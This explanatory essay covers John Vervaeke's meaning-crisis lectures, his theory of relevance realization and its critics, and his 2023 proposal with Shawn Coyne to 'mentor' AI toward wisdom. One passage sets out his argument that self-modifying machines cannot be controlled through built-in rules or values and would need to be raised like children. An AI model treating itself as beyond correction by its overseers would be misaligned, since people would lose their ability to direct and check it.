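# John Vervaeke, the "meaning crisis" and the proposal to raise AI toward wisdom

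## The meaning crisis and the 2019 lecture series

John Vervaeke is a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, best known for *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a series of 50 lectures he posted on YouTube in 2019. In the lectures he argues that people in modern societies have lost much of their felt connection to themselves, to one another and to the world, and that the causes go back centuries in Western thought. In 2023 he and the editor Shawn Coyne proposed that people should raise AI systems toward rationality and wisdom, roughly as parents raise a child. The proposal takes most of its vocabulary from the lectures.

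Vervaeke has taught at the University of Toronto since 1994, according to an author's note from Open Book Publishers. His staff page there, *John Vervaeke*, lists him as director of the cognitive science programme and an associate professor of psychology in the "teaching stream", a post mainly devoted to teaching. The Pari Center's *John Vervaeke*, however, describes him as a former director. His doctorate is in philosophy. He also taught a course on Buddhism and cognitive science for fifteen years, and the series combines the two subjects as well.

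Each lecture lasts about an hour. According to *[Lecture Club] Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, a discussion thread on the rationalist forum LessWrong, the first 25 cover the history of philosophy, religion and culture, the next 20 the cognitive science of wisdom and meaning, and the last five recent philosophy. Vervaeke discusses Socrates, Jesus, the Buddha, Nietzsche, Jung and Heidegger, among others. In his introduction to *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke (2019) blames a deeper cultural crisis for rising anxiety, depression and suicide, and says that people will need to salvage resources from the past to get out of it.

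### What Vervaeke means by meaning

In Vervaeke's view, human beings are always prone to self-deception and despair. Most cultures developed practices to counter both, a shared framework that explained and justified the practices, and a community in which people could carry them out. In *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing*, Vervaeke defines the meaning crisis as the gradual loss of the practices, the framework and the community. The term therefore refers primarily to this loss, and only secondarily to how people feel as a result.

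The crisis concerns "meaning in life", which Vervaeke distinguishes from "the meaning of life". The meaning of life would be a cosmic plan for people to discover, and he is agnostic about whether one exists. Meaning in life is whatever makes people judge their lives worth living despite failure and frustration, and psychologists can study it with questionnaires. In 2016 the psychologists Martela and Steger divided it into three parts. Coherence is the sense that one's life and experience fit together. Purpose is an overarching goal that orders smaller ones. Significance is harder to define, but is roughly a connection to something real and valuable. Vervaeke says video games offer all three, with their clear rules, quests and levels to climb. He takes their appeal as a sign of what players lack elsewhere.

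Four years later Costin and Vignoles proposed another component, mattering, the feeling that one's actions make a difference in the world. Vervaeke ranks it first among the components in *The Metaphysics of Mattering*, a paper that began as a conference talk in March 2024. He does so partly because Costin and Vignoles found that mattering counts for more than purpose when people judge how meaningful their lives are. He adds that our culture reduces meaning to purpose because purpose suits capitalism.

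The rest of the case is philosophical. People often say they want to be connected to something larger than themselves, but they cannot mean this literally. To find out what they mean, Vervaeke suggests asking what you want to exist even if you do not, how real it is, and how much difference you make to it now. A parent can usually answer all three questions. On this reading, significance and mattering are two directions of one relation, because the thing is important to you and you are important to it. He calls this relation *religio*, a Latin word he translates as binding or connectedness, and he intends the religious overtone.

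Fairly good evidence links connection to others with a sense of meaning. The University of Bristol's *Social connections and health are key to meaning in life* reports that, among more than 3,300 young adults, those with more emotional and practical support also felt more meaning. This fits Vervaeke's account of what meaning consists of, but it doesn't show whether people used to have more of it.

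### How the connection broke

The most compact version of the history is a chapter in a book on zombie films and what they express about Western culture. In *An Introduction to the Genealogy of the Meaning Crisis*, Vervaeke, Mastropietro and Miscevic (2017) describe a medieval worldview with three interlocking "orders". The nomological order came from Aristotle, who held that the mind grasps the real structure of things, much as a hand takes the shape of what it holds, and that everything in the cosmos moves toward its proper place. Christianity supplied the narrative order, a single story from creation through fall to redemption in which each life had a part. In the normative order, a person climbed a ladder of being toward God by reason and love.

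In their account, all three broke down between the Black Death and Galileo. The plague loosened social ties and encouraged a new sense of self-determination. Rhineland mystics began to treat union with God as a surrender of the will, whereas earlier thinkers had treated it as the highest achievement of reason. William of Ockham put God's will ahead of God's reason and held that the order people find in the world is a product of language. Luther made salvation a matter of accepting arbitrary grace, and Protestant countries closed their monasteries, which had trained people in wisdom while the universities gave them knowledge. Then Copernicus showed that an experience could pass every test Aristotle had set for it (a healthy eye, a clear medium, the agreement of others) and still be wrong. Galileo's work on inertia removed purpose from the explanation of motion altogether.

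This is fairly standard intellectual history, and the causal claims are looser than the chronological telling makes them seem. For instance, if the loss of the monasteries did so much harm, then Catholic countries, which kept theirs for longer, should have suffered less. Vervaeke and his co-authors do not make this comparison.

What remained was science, and here Vervaeke's complaint is about a gap. The scientific worldview offers to explain everything, yet it has no settled account of the truth-seeking and meaning-making that scientists themselves rely on. We are, in Vervaeke's phrase, "the ontological hole in the scientific ontology", and a picture of the world with no place in it for the person who drew it does not cohere. One can accept that the gap exists and still doubt that it makes anyone miserable. Few people look to ontology for a sense of being at home. Stogsdill, in *Meaning in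 Life*, an essay critical of Vervaeke, makes a related point: science is neutral about whether life has meaning, and nobody has to become a materialist because some scientists are. (Stogsdill grants that Vervaeke does not blame science itself.)

### Four kinds of knowing

Vervaeke's diagnosis next distinguishes four kinds of knowing, all of which are involved in learning to swim. Propositional knowing is knowing that something is so. A beginner can read that a body with full lungs floats and that one should breathe out under water, but this is not enough to stay afloat. Procedural knowing is the skill itself, the timing of kick, stroke and breath. Perspectival knowing is a sense of what it is like to be in the water and what to notice there. A frightened beginner notices the depth and the distance to the wall, while a practised swimmer feels the water as something to push against. Participatory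 knowing comes from being changed to fit one's surroundings. After enough summers the person is a swimmer, and the lake they used to walk round as a hazard has become a place to cross. People tend to notice this kind of knowing when it fails. In *The Boats in Boston Harbor*, Marlow explains Vervaeke's idea as the sense one loses in a foreign culture, when oneself and one's surroundings do not fit together.

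Vervaeke holds that propositional knowing depends on the other three kinds, because stating or inferring anything already requires a sense of what is relevant, and no list of propositions can supply that. He calls the underlying process relevance realization, and it is central to his argument about machines. He also holds that meaning in life is made in the three non-propositional kinds. He argues that modern culture treats knowledge as a matter of being certain of propositions and neglects the rest, which he calls "propositional tyranny". A person under its influence who feels disconnected will look for a better theory or ideology, which on this account is the wrong kind of remedy because it supplies only more propositions.

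A second confusion, between two kinds of needs, makes matters worse. Vervaeke said on the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that some needs are met by having something and others only by becoming a certain kind of person. The needs for maturity and love are of the second kind, but the market sells cars in place of maturity and sex in place of love.

People deceive themselves because any limited mind has to ignore nearly everything in order to act. Ignoring most things makes people intelligent, but it also leads them to ignore the wrong things. Removing this bias would also remove the intelligence, so people need practices for continually correcting it. The old practices belonged to religions that many people can no longer believe in. When Vervaeke asks his students where they go for information, they hold up their phones. When he asks about knowledge, they say science, with some hesitation,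 and when he asks about wisdom, he mostly gets an anxious silence.

### The remedy

No single exercise reaches all four kinds of knowing, so Vervaeke recommends an "ecology of practices", a set in which each practice makes up for the weaknesses of the others. It includes meditation and contemplation, conversation in which people examine their beliefs together, movement disciplines such as tai chi, and imaginative exercises that he calls "serious play". For example, someone who only meditates may become certain of a private insight, and a good conversation partner can find the flaw in it. The practices also need a community and a shared worldview. Many of his students have no religion and put together their own routines without a tradition or an independent check.

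For years Vervaeke called the project a "religion that's not a religion", meaning an institution that serves the purposes of a religion without requiring belief in the supernatural. According to Stogsdill, he has since moved to the milder term "philosophical silk road", but has also said that he wants to "steal the culture", as early Christianity did with Rome.

Stogsdill, who meditated seriously for decades, points to research on derealization, an adverse effect of meditation in which ordinary life comes to seem dreamlike or unreal. Stogsdill suspects that something similar leads Vervaeke to underrate how meaningful other people's lives are. That is guesswork about Vervaeke, but the warning about meditation deserves attention and lends some support to the view that nobody should rely on meditation alone.

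David Chapman, a writer on meaning whose doctoral work in AI dealt with the same problem of relevance, raises a more basic objection. In Vervaeke's history, meaning was not a problem in the Bronze Age but became one in the "axial age", when the classical philosophies and several world religions took shape. People responded with meditation and philosophical dialogue. Chapman argues in *Meaning lost or muddled by metaphysics* that these practices did not solve the problem then, and asks why we should expect them to solve it now. Chapman admits to having watched only about two of the lectures, but the question is fair. Vervaeke's best answer is probably that the problems are permanent and the practices were only meant to keep them in check.

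### Has felt meaning declined?

Vervaeke has backed the diagnosis in talks with a survey figure. In one, transcribed in Petersonsphere's *How the Light Gets In*, he told a British audience that 80% of people in a 2019 national survey felt their lives were meaningless. Stogsdill traced the figure to a publicity poll for Yakult, the maker of a probiotic drink, so it should carry no weight. The Sun's *Nine in ten young Brits believe their life lacks purpose* (2019) reported that 89% of those aged 16 to 29 said their lives lacked purpose or meaning, as did 80% across all ages and 55% of the over-60s. Foust's *89 Percent of British Young Adults Say Life Has No Meaning* gave the sample as 1,500 people. In Grocery Trader, a trade magazine, Yakult's PR manager linked the findings to the company's wish to introduce the British to *ikigai*, a Japanese idea of purpose.

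Official UK figures do not show a meaning crisis. In 2018, people in the UK rated the things they did in life as worthwhile at an average of 7.88 out of 10, according to the UK government's *Doing worthwhile things in life*. In 2025, the Office for National Statistics found a similar level of contentment.

| UK measure, from the ONS | Latest figure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who rate what they do as low in worth | 3.9% (October to December 2025) | Stable since the same months of 2020 |
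| Adults who often or always feel lonely | 6.1% (April 2026) | No change in the short or longer term |
| Adults with some evidence of depression or anxiety | 24.6% (2023 to 2024) | Up from 19.7% in 2018 to 2019 |

These numbers, from the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026), are awkward for Vervaeke, who cites worsening mental health and loneliness as symptoms of lost meaning. Mental health has worsened, but over roughly the same years loneliness did not grow, and the share of people who find little worth in what they do did not change. If a shortage of meaning were driving the distress, one would expect that share to have risen.

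The data have limits. The late 2020 figures date from the pandemic, when well-being was unusually poor, and "worthwhile" is close in meaning to "meaningful" but not the same. The wording of such questions matters a good deal. YouGov's *Does life have meaning?* found that 59% of Britons think life has a meaning and 26% think it has none, but it asked about cosmic meaning, which Vervaeke sets aside. Above all, a few years of British surveys cannot test a claim about six centuries, and there are no surveys from the Middle Ages to compare them with.

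Vervaeke could reply that he defined the crisis as a loss of practices, and that people may lack them without noticing. This reply is consistent, but it makes the crisis compatible with a contented population, so he can no longer offer unhappiness statistics as evidence. Religious practice has declined in many Western countries, but, as Stogsdill says, a person who leaves a religion that has stopped making sense may end up with more meaning.

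Others agree that something is wrong but doubt that it is a loss of meaning. Chapman argues that people understand meaning better now than ever before, and that the trouble comes from an assumption inherited from the Greeks that real meanings must be perfectly definite. When meanings turn out to be vague and shifting, people conclude that there are none. In a conversation in Rovere and Vernon (2025), the psychotherapist Mark Vernon says there are too many competing meanings and no way to rank them. The worthwhileness figures fit these two accounts somewhat better than they fit Vervaeke's, because neither requires ordinary people to feel empty.

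### Whose crisis?

The genealogy in the 2017 chapter is entirely European, and the author's note from Open Book Publishers says that the crisis besets Western culture. In later work, Vervaeke writes about human beings in general. A sympathetic post on the Second Renaissance forum, *Counter perspectives on John Vervaeke*, objects to this generalization. The post argues that community and ritual still ground people's sense of meaning in much of the Global South and in Indigenous and Islamic traditions, and that where they no longer do, the cause was often colonialism or economic extraction imposed by outsiders rather than gradual decline from within.

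Vervaeke came closest to replying before the post appeared, in *John Vervaeke*, a 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He describes the crisis as a combination of two things: absurdity, anxiety and alienation threaten people everywhere and always (he cites Ecclesiastes), and particular historical forces have stripped away the means of dealing with them. He can therefore call the vulnerability universal and the history local, but this concedes most of the objection, since half of the 50-lecture series is about that history.

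In their book, Vervaeke and colleagues discuss the "domicide", or destruction of a home, of the Grassy Narrows First Nation, an Indigenous community in Ontario. The European story of Ockham and Luther does little to explain what happened there. The forum post also points to Sufi disciplines of watchfulness, remembrance and reflection, which train attention in much the way Vervaeke recommends but are almost entirely absent from the series. He could easily add them, and he has good reason to on his own theory, because a living tradition still has the community and framework that he says his students lack.

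## What Vervaeke says machines lack: intelligence, rationality and wisdom

Vervaeke's thinking about machines begins with a difficulty that early AI researchers called the frame problem. They wanted programs to reason in logic about what an action changes, and found that they also had to spell out what it leaves alone. Painting a door changes its colour, but the programmer must add that the door stays on its hinges and the house stays where it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains that philosophers saw a wider question behind this, about how anyone decides on the basis of what is relevant without first considering everything that is not. Vervaeke calls the ability to do this relevance realization. In a symposium talk in Leiden, the Vervaeke Foundation's *The Crossroads of Predictive Processing and Relevance Realization*, he said that researchers have largely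 solved the logical puzzle, but that the wider question is still the core issue for anyone who wants to build artificial general intelligence.

### Why nobody can check everything

Considering everything is hopeless even in a small, closed world. In *Ep. 27 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Problem Formulation*, Vervaeke uses the example of chess, which he credits to the psychologist Keith Holyoak. A player has about 30 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 60 turns, so the number of possible lines of play is

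30^60 = 10^(60 × log₁₀ 30) ≈ 10^88.6 ≈ 4 × 10^88.

The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A computer that checked a billion billion lines every second would need about 10^53 times the present age of the universe to finish.

Chess programs, like people, do not play this way. They examine a tiny part of the tree and estimate which positions look promising. The number therefore rules out exhaustive search but not computation. Vervaeke adds that the shortcuts also need explaining. A rule of thumb such as "control the centre" helps only someone who already knows which features of the situation count. Kwisthout (2012), in *Relevancy in Problem Solving*, showed that even finding a minimal set of relevant features is intractable in general. This limit also applies to brains, so it gives people no advantage over machines.

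*Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012) argued that the problem affects the whole field. It argued that the usual components of a theory of mind presuppose relevance and so cannot explain it. Vervaeke gives examples in his essay for Humanum Review. Representing something as a cup means selecting, from its countless properties, the few that matter for the task at hand. The sentence "today will be windy" has the same logical implications for everybody, but a sailor and a person staying in to watch films will draw different conclusions from it. The rule "be kind" requires one thing toward a child and another toward a stranger. Further rules for applying it would need rules of their own, and only a skill of judgment ends this regress.

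Vervaeke therefore holds that propositional knowing depends on the other kinds. The examples are persuasive against the older kind of AI, in which programmers wrote knowledge as explicit sentences and rules. They are less persuasive against a neural network, which has no set of rules for kindness. Its response to a request depends on the whole context and on millions of small adjustments made in training, which is at least closer to a skill than to a rule.

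### Attention as a balance of opposites

Vervaeke and his co-authors compare relevance to fitness in biology. They do not look for a feature that all relevant things share, because there is none, just as no trait makes an animal fit in every environment. Darwin could still describe the process by which animals come to fit their environments.

Their proposal is economic. An organism has limited energy, time and attention, and must keep deciding how to divide them between competing options. One such trade-off is between general and special tools. A hammer does one thing very well, but hands are more useful overall because they do many things fairly well. Another is between exploiting a known source of food and exploring for a better one, as an animal that only ever does one of these will starve.

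A third trade-off is familiar from statistics. A straight line through scattered data points misses most of them but may predict new points well, while a curve that passes through every point may predict badly. In the standard formula,

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise,

where bias comes from missing real patterns and variance from treating accidents of the sample as patterns. Making a model more flexible usually reduces bias and increases variance. The best balance depends on the environment, so no rule can fix it in advance.

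Vervaeke says the brain relies on "opponent processing", in which two opposed processes correct each other. One branch of the nervous system prepares the body for threats and opportunities while another calms it down, and together they keep arousal roughly suited to the situation. Attention works similarly. Mind-wandering produces possible things to think about, and the effort to stay on task eliminates most of them. Vervaeke compares this to variation and selection in evolution, with the cycle of sensing and moving taking the place of reproduction.

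Engineers already do some of this. In the same talk, Vervaeke points out that they switch off parts of a neural network during training to keep it from fitting its data too closely, and he says he and his colleagues proposed ways to mechanize opponent processing. So nothing in the 2012 account obviously excludes machines.

In a 2022 paper, Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke connected the account with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. A surprising shape in fog is weaker evidence than the same shape in daylight, so the brain has to weight each error by how reliable it expects the signal to be, a process called precision weighting. According to *Exploring the Mind*, an interview with Vervaeke, the paper attributes our ability to ignore things intelligently to trade-offs in this weighting. He compares predictive processing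 to genetics and relevance realization to the evolution that emerges from it.

Vervaeke himself noticed a risk of circularity here. If precision weighting means giving weight to whatever is relevant to the task, then the theory assumes what it set out to explain. He thinks that later work on how the brain tracks its errors over time avoids this. But *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that attempts to solve the problem with active inference, a form of predictive processing that includes action, are inadequate, and that every other framework in cognitive science has failed too. Relevance realization is best regarded as a good description of the problem and a plausible sketch of a mechanism.

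### Why intelligence does not bring wisdom

Vervaeke defines intelligence as the capacity to realize relevance across many kinds of situation. For him, rationality is the learned, reflective correction of the self-deception that intelligence produces, which takes much more than logic. Wisdom applies this correction to a whole life. In *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, Vervaeke and Ferraro describe it as a transformation of how a person thinks, feels and perceives that makes their life better in some comprehensive way. Unlike knowledge, which overcomes ignorance, wisdom overcomes foolishness and strengthens a person's connection to what matters.

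Greater intelligence does not bring rationality, because intelligence depends on ignoring things. An investor who has become attached to a company notices good news about it and dismisses bad news, and a more intelligent investor will find more good news. Such a person needs an insight, which for Vervaeke means realizing that something they had dismissed is relevant. Practice can make insights more likely, but searching faster for more of the same evidence will not.

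Vervaeke uses "rationality" more loosely in some of his joint work. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which Vervaeke co-wrote, defines rationality as knowing how to do the appropriate thing in a situation. By that definition, a bacterium that swims away from a toxin is rational. But it cannot reflect on its mistakes, so it lacks the kind of rationality Vervaeke wants machines to have.

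### The claims about language models

In Leiden, Vervaeke called language models "parasitic" on human relevance realization and said they do not "yet" have this ability themselves. They learn from text whose writers had already decided what was worth mentioning. In 2023 and 2024, he also argued that the models lack general intelligence because their scores are uneven, that they confabulate, and that they do not care about truth.

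The claim about borrowing is largely right about where the ability came from. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, shares much of Vervaeke's framework and agrees that language models have no drives of their own. But he argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, which allows them to focus on what is relevant. An ability acquired from others is still an ability, and children also learn from adults what to pay attention to. Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks such as programming, so part of what a model treats as relevant comes from what worked. Jaeger and colleagues answer that someone else still sets the target in such training. That is true, but the objection is now about whose goals the machine pursues, and no longer about whether it can find what is relevant to them.

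The argument from uneven scores is weaker. Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence in 1904, after finding that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. In its simplest form,

score of person i on test j = (weight of test j × general ability of person i) + a part specific to i and j.

The general factor explains correlations between test scores across many test-takers. A single test-taker's scores can't show such correlations, and an uneven profile may mean only that the specific parts are large. Researchers would have to give many tests to many models to find out whether language models have a general factor.

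*FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, shows that people are uneven too. It includes questions about real scenes, some on relations between objects (which is closer, which is on the left) and some on whether objects lie within a given distance. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

| Accuracy on real scenes | People | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) |
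|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Distance thresholds | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |
| Difference, in points | 15.9 | 8.6 | 8.9 |

The people's results were more uneven than the models' across these two kinds of question, but nobody would conclude from this that people lack general intelligence. People also beat all the base models on simulated scenes, so the models' advantage is not universal.

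A better argument for Vervaeke would be that models weigh evidence differently from people. *CogGym* (2026) offers some support. When new participants repeated experiments on human judgment, their answers agreed with the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62 against the original participants. These scores measure agreement with people, not whether the answers are right. The models tended to be too confident where people gave graded answers. Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 also tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments, so the weakness is probably not specific to one company's training. This overlap is not evidence for or against a general factor, though, because it mostly reflects how hard the experiments are.

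Language models sometimes confabulate, stating falsehoods fluently. But Vervaeke cannot use this to show that they lack intelligence, since he holds that intelligence itself makes any agent prone to such errors. At most, it shows that they lack rationality. *FlowBench* has a human parallel. On questions about which objects were nearer after something had moved, people scored only 54% when the movement changed the answer, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement.

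Vervaeke holds that things can matter only to a being with real needs, one that has to keep itself going from moment to moment. A language model has no such needs, so on this view it does not care about truth however often it is right, and no test score could prove otherwise. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2025) draw a related contrast that is easier to investigate. An organism's model of the world has to control the consequences of its actions, whereas generative AI learns its model passively. If they are right, part of the gap between organisms and AI should narrow as AI systems learn more by acting.

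### The argument that cognition is not computation

The 2024 paper goes much further than the one from 2012. Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization, and that cognition is therefore not computation.

They start from a distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, somebody has already defined the goal, the possible moves and the relevant facts. Organisms live in a large world, where nobody has defined these in advance. Before an organism can apply any rule, it must turn a vague situation into a definite problem. They argue that it cannot do this by solving a formal problem, because choosing what to search through would be another search, which would need its own limits, and so on without end.

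The next premise is that organisms manage this because they maintain themselves, a property called autopoiesis. A cell builds the enzymes that drive its chemistry, and the chemistry supplies the materials for more enzymes, inside a membrane that the cell also builds and repairs. If the process stops, the cell dies. The cell therefore has the goal of continuing, which nobody assigned to it. Relative to that goal, sugar is good for a bacterium and a toxin is bad, so it moves toward sugar and away from toxins. On this account, it does so without awareness or intention.

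The authors then claim that nobody can completely formalize the process. When an organism acts, it changes what its surroundings offer, which changes its goals and the actions open to it. No one can list all the possibilities in advance, as a formal model requires. The authors also draw on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that algorithmic models must remain incomplete for any system whose working parts produce one another. They compare these limits to Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich formal system leaves some truths unprovable. They conclude that agency, cognition and consciousness are fundamentally not computational, and that a purely algorithmic system able to think and act like a human being is "a pipe dream".

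The bacterium is a problem for this argument. The authors call its steering an "evolved automatism", inherited from ancestors that happened to respond well. Natural selection framed the problem for it, which stopped the regress. If a process outside the individual can do that for a bacterium, it is hard to see why training could not do the same for a neural network. The authors would reply that the bacterium's goal is its own, because it must keep itself alive, while people impose the network's goal from outside. This may well be right, but it concerns who owns the goal and does not show that an algorithm cannot work out what is relevant.

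Gödel's theorem doesn't help much either, because it concerns what one can prove inside formal systems, and extending it to the living world is an analogy. Jaeger and colleagues ask whether it is surprising that the world resists complete formalization if mathematics does, but that would still need a proof. Mossio and colleagues challenged Rosen on technical grounds in 2009 by simulating his model of a self-producing system in a standard formalism for computation. In a note, Jaeger and colleagues respond that a simulation repeats calculations, whereas a cell physically builds its own parts, and that the issue is whether one can formalize life, not whether one can compute it.

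They also allow that algorithms may mimic relevance realization or approximate parts of it. For many practical purposes, this is a large concession. If a program picks out the relevant facts in a legal case, the client has little reason to mind that it only mimicked the process. The distinction matters more for questions about what a machine is, such as whether it understands or cares, and those questions interest Vervaeke most. However, any success by a machine can count as mimicry, so it is hard to say what evidence would change their minds.

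### Relevance realization as a design for software

Computer scientists have since turned the theory into a working program. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) describes R3Con, a three-phase system designed to help language models answer questions about collections of documents too large to read at once. The system uses two principles from Vervaeke's work: relevance depends on the task, and it emerges through repeated interaction with one's surroundings.

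First, a language model reads each document together with the question and its own summaries of all the other documents, and writes down what the document contributes. It does this twice, the second time without seeing its earlier summary of that document, so that it can interpret the document afresh. Next, it designs a structure to suit the question, such as a table or a graph, and fills it in from the original documents. Finally, a coding agent, a model that writes and runs small programs, uses the result to find the answer.

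Their running example is the question of how many people Dracula killed in Bram Stoker's novel, which consists of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. A ship's captain writes in his log that he will tie his hands to the wheel, and a newspaper reports an unidentified corpse lashed to the helm of a ship. Neither document alone shows that the captain died as one of Dracula's victims. After the first round, R3Con's summary of the log described the captain as surviving the final entry, but after the second it counted him among the dead. R3Con found all 13 victims in the novel, while all nine rival systems missed the deaths on the ship.

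R3Con also beat the best rival on two standard tests, by 19.9 percentage points on CorpusQA, which requires combining information from hundreds of documents, and by 8.4 points on Loong. On Loong, R3Con with a 4-billion-parameter model beat every rival running a 35-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, R3Con also did better than Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5, at less than a third of the cost.

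This is good evidence that the theory is a useful source of design ideas, but it isn't evidence that human minds work this way. An engineer could also have thought of rereading documents in the light of other documents without the theory. Theologitis and colleagues cite the 2024 paper in support of their principles, although it denies that algorithms can realize relevance. Jaeger and colleagues could say that R3Con never left its small world, because people supplied the question, the documents and the number of rounds. Even so, R3Con identified the corpse in the newspaper as relevant by processing another document, without anyone having specified that it mattered.

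### "No machine" and "not yet"

Vervaeke's position is not entirely consistent. In his Humanum essay, he describes artificial general intelligence as having already arrived and as transforming how people live and work, but in Leiden he said that language models still lack the ability that general intelligence depends on. The essay treats AI mainly as a late stage of the meaning crisis. That worry does not depend on whether the machines are intelligent, since a flood of information could crowd out wisdom either way.

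Vervaeke's proposal to raise AI toward wisdom is in sharper tension with the 2024 paper, which ends by saying that life is meaningful and precious, and that "No machine will ever understand that." He can consistently hold both views if the AI he wants to raise is very different from a language model. The paper defines a machine as the physical implementation of an algorithm, so an artificial thing that produced and repaired itself, and could die, would not be a machine in this sense. It might then have needs, and so something to care about.

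## The proposal in "Mentoring the Machines"

In April 2023, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, Vervaeke posted a video essay of almost two hours, *AI: The Coming Thresholds and The Path We Must Take*. The day before he planned to record it, he told viewers of *John Vervaeke Live Q and A 2023 04 16* that he had been preparing for three weeks and had spent six or seven hours walking with the entrepreneur Jordan Hall to try out ideas. The essay covers the science of AI, then the philosophy and the spiritual consequences. It ends by warning that humanity faces a *kairos* (Greek for a decisive moment).

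Shawn Coyne got in touch almost immediately. He had founded Story Grid, a company that publishes books and teaches writing, and was already working with Vervaeke on a book version of the lectures. Coyne thought the essay important but too academic for most people, and offered to make it accessible without oversimplifying it. Vervaeke doubted that Coyne could do this until he read the first draft. Coyne then wrote most of the narrative and supplied the metaphors, while Vervaeke kept track of the argument and the science. According to The Unspeakable Podcast, they wanted readers to think about how their own choices affect the development of AI.

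They planned a serial in four short parts, followed by a complete volume in December 2023.

| Part | Subject | Planned date (2023) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | How to think about AI | 1 August | Appeared on time |
| Origins | The history of AI | 5 September | Out by early 2024 |
| Thresholds | How machines might become conscious, rational and wise | October | Coyne was still writing it in 2024 |
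| Alignment | Recommendations | November | No clear sign of publication |

One bookseller dates the first part of Vervaeke and Coyne's *Mentoring the Machines* (2023) to 30 July. The second, *Mentoring the Machines: Origins*, has 120 pages and presents AI as the latest attempt to crack one of nature's codes, after the atomic bomb in 1945 and the structure of DNA in 1953. Open Library's record for *Mentoring the Machines: Thresholds* dates from 18 July 2023, before any part was on sale, so it shows only that the publisher had announced the title. The parts meant to contain the detailed science and the recommendations seem to be missing. Anyone assessing the proposal therefore has to rely mainly on the video essay and on Vervaeke and Coyne's later conversations about it.

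### The argument in steps

Vervaeke makes no forecasts. He thinks people are bad at extrapolating exponential curves, and he found the predictions of utopia and of extinction within a year equally ridiculous. He prefers to identify thresholds, points at which people must choose whether to give machines a further capacity. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are becoming powerful, but they confabulate and cannot properly correct themselves, which makes them dangerous.
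2. Proper self-correction requires caring about the truth. A system that does not care whether it is wrong has no reason to look for its mistakes.
3. Only something with needs can care, and only something that continually maintains itself has needs. The machine would therefore have to be alive in some sense, and have a body.
4. It would also need other machines like itself, because no single mind suits every environment, and because minds develop standards by holding one another to account.
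5. None of this will happen by itself. Each addition is a threshold, and people can refuse it.
6. Nobody can control a machine with all these capacities by writing rules or values into it, because it will be able to change itself.
7. People should therefore bring up such machines as they bring up children, so that they come to love what is true, good and beautiful.

The least familiar step in the argument is that a machine would need other machines. In *John Vervaeke Live Q and A 2023 05 28*, Vervaeke says that a machine working on a cosmic scale would have to fit its surroundings differently from one working on a microscopic scale. There would therefore have to be many machines, and they would have to share what they learned through a culture. They would not need generations of biological evolution to do so. He points out that there is no good evidence of much biological change when human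 culture took off in the Upper Palaeolithic.

People could decline to build any of this, and giving machines bodies would take a great deal of money, energy and metal. But Vervaeke thinks refusing has a drawback too, because it would leave the world with ever more powerful systems that imitate intelligence and do not detect their own errors. He expects those systems' expensive mistakes to push investors toward machines that can correct themselves.

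Vervaeke sums up the last step as "align them to God", which he means non-theistically. He argues that reality would be inexhaustibly complex for any machine, however intelligent, so a machine that cared about the truth would discover how little it knew and become humble. He calls such machines "silicon sages" and describes three possible outcomes. The machines might become enlightened and help people do the same, as enlightened beings are supposed to. They might be unable to become enlightened, in which case people would learn what is distinctive about themselves. Or they might become enlightened and leave, like the AI in the film *Her*. He considers this the least likely outcome, because the sages of the past did not behave that way.

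### Correction without caring

Few people would dispute that a powerful system prone to undetected errors is dangerous, but it is much less clear that only a system that cares can correct itself. R3Con, the document-reading program described earlier, has no body or needs, yet it corrected its own mistake about the ship's captain in *Dracula*. A thermostat also corrects its own errors, in a very limited way.

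Vervaeke would say that people had set the standard of success for R3Con, and that a rational being must also be able to question that standard. This is a fair distinction, but it weakens the case for taking the risk. Most of the expensive failures he expects, such as a false citation or a program that doesn't run, fall short of standards that people already have. Companies can reduce these failures with better checking, so investors would have little reason to pay for artificial life as well.

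His own favourite analogy supports the same conclusion. Early in 2024 he discussed the essay with Jonathan Pageau, an Orthodox Christian icon carver and speaker on symbolism, and the Catholic philosopher D. C. Schindler. To show that an artificial thing can be the real thing, he said that aeroplanes really fly rather than just simulate flight. He added that engineers had discovered along the way that lift and propulsion, which birds' wings provide together, can be separated. Intelligence and life might also be separable, even though they occur together in every animal.

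### Made or begotten

Schindler doubted that anyone could build a living mind. He held that intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of behaving. In his view, a living thing has a unity that comes before its parts and relates them to one another from within. Parents pass this unity on when they beget a child, whereas a maker starts with separate parts and puts them together. Pageau objected to the child analogy on similar grounds. He said that what people make derives from them, so an AI can only extend the power of its owners or live as a parasite on human consciousness.

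Vervaeke replied that people also make their children, first biologically and then through culture. He added that engineers don't assemble a neural network the way a carpenter assembles a table, since the network organizes itself during training. He agreed with Schindler that intelligence is a way of being, but he thinks science can now explain an organism's unity by how the whole constrains its parts. He also pointed out that a human body is a society of living things. Schindler answered that a constraint requires something that already exists to constrain, and suggested that an artificial organism would have to be derived from a living one, as a clone is. Vervaeke thought they might have reached a clash of intuitions.

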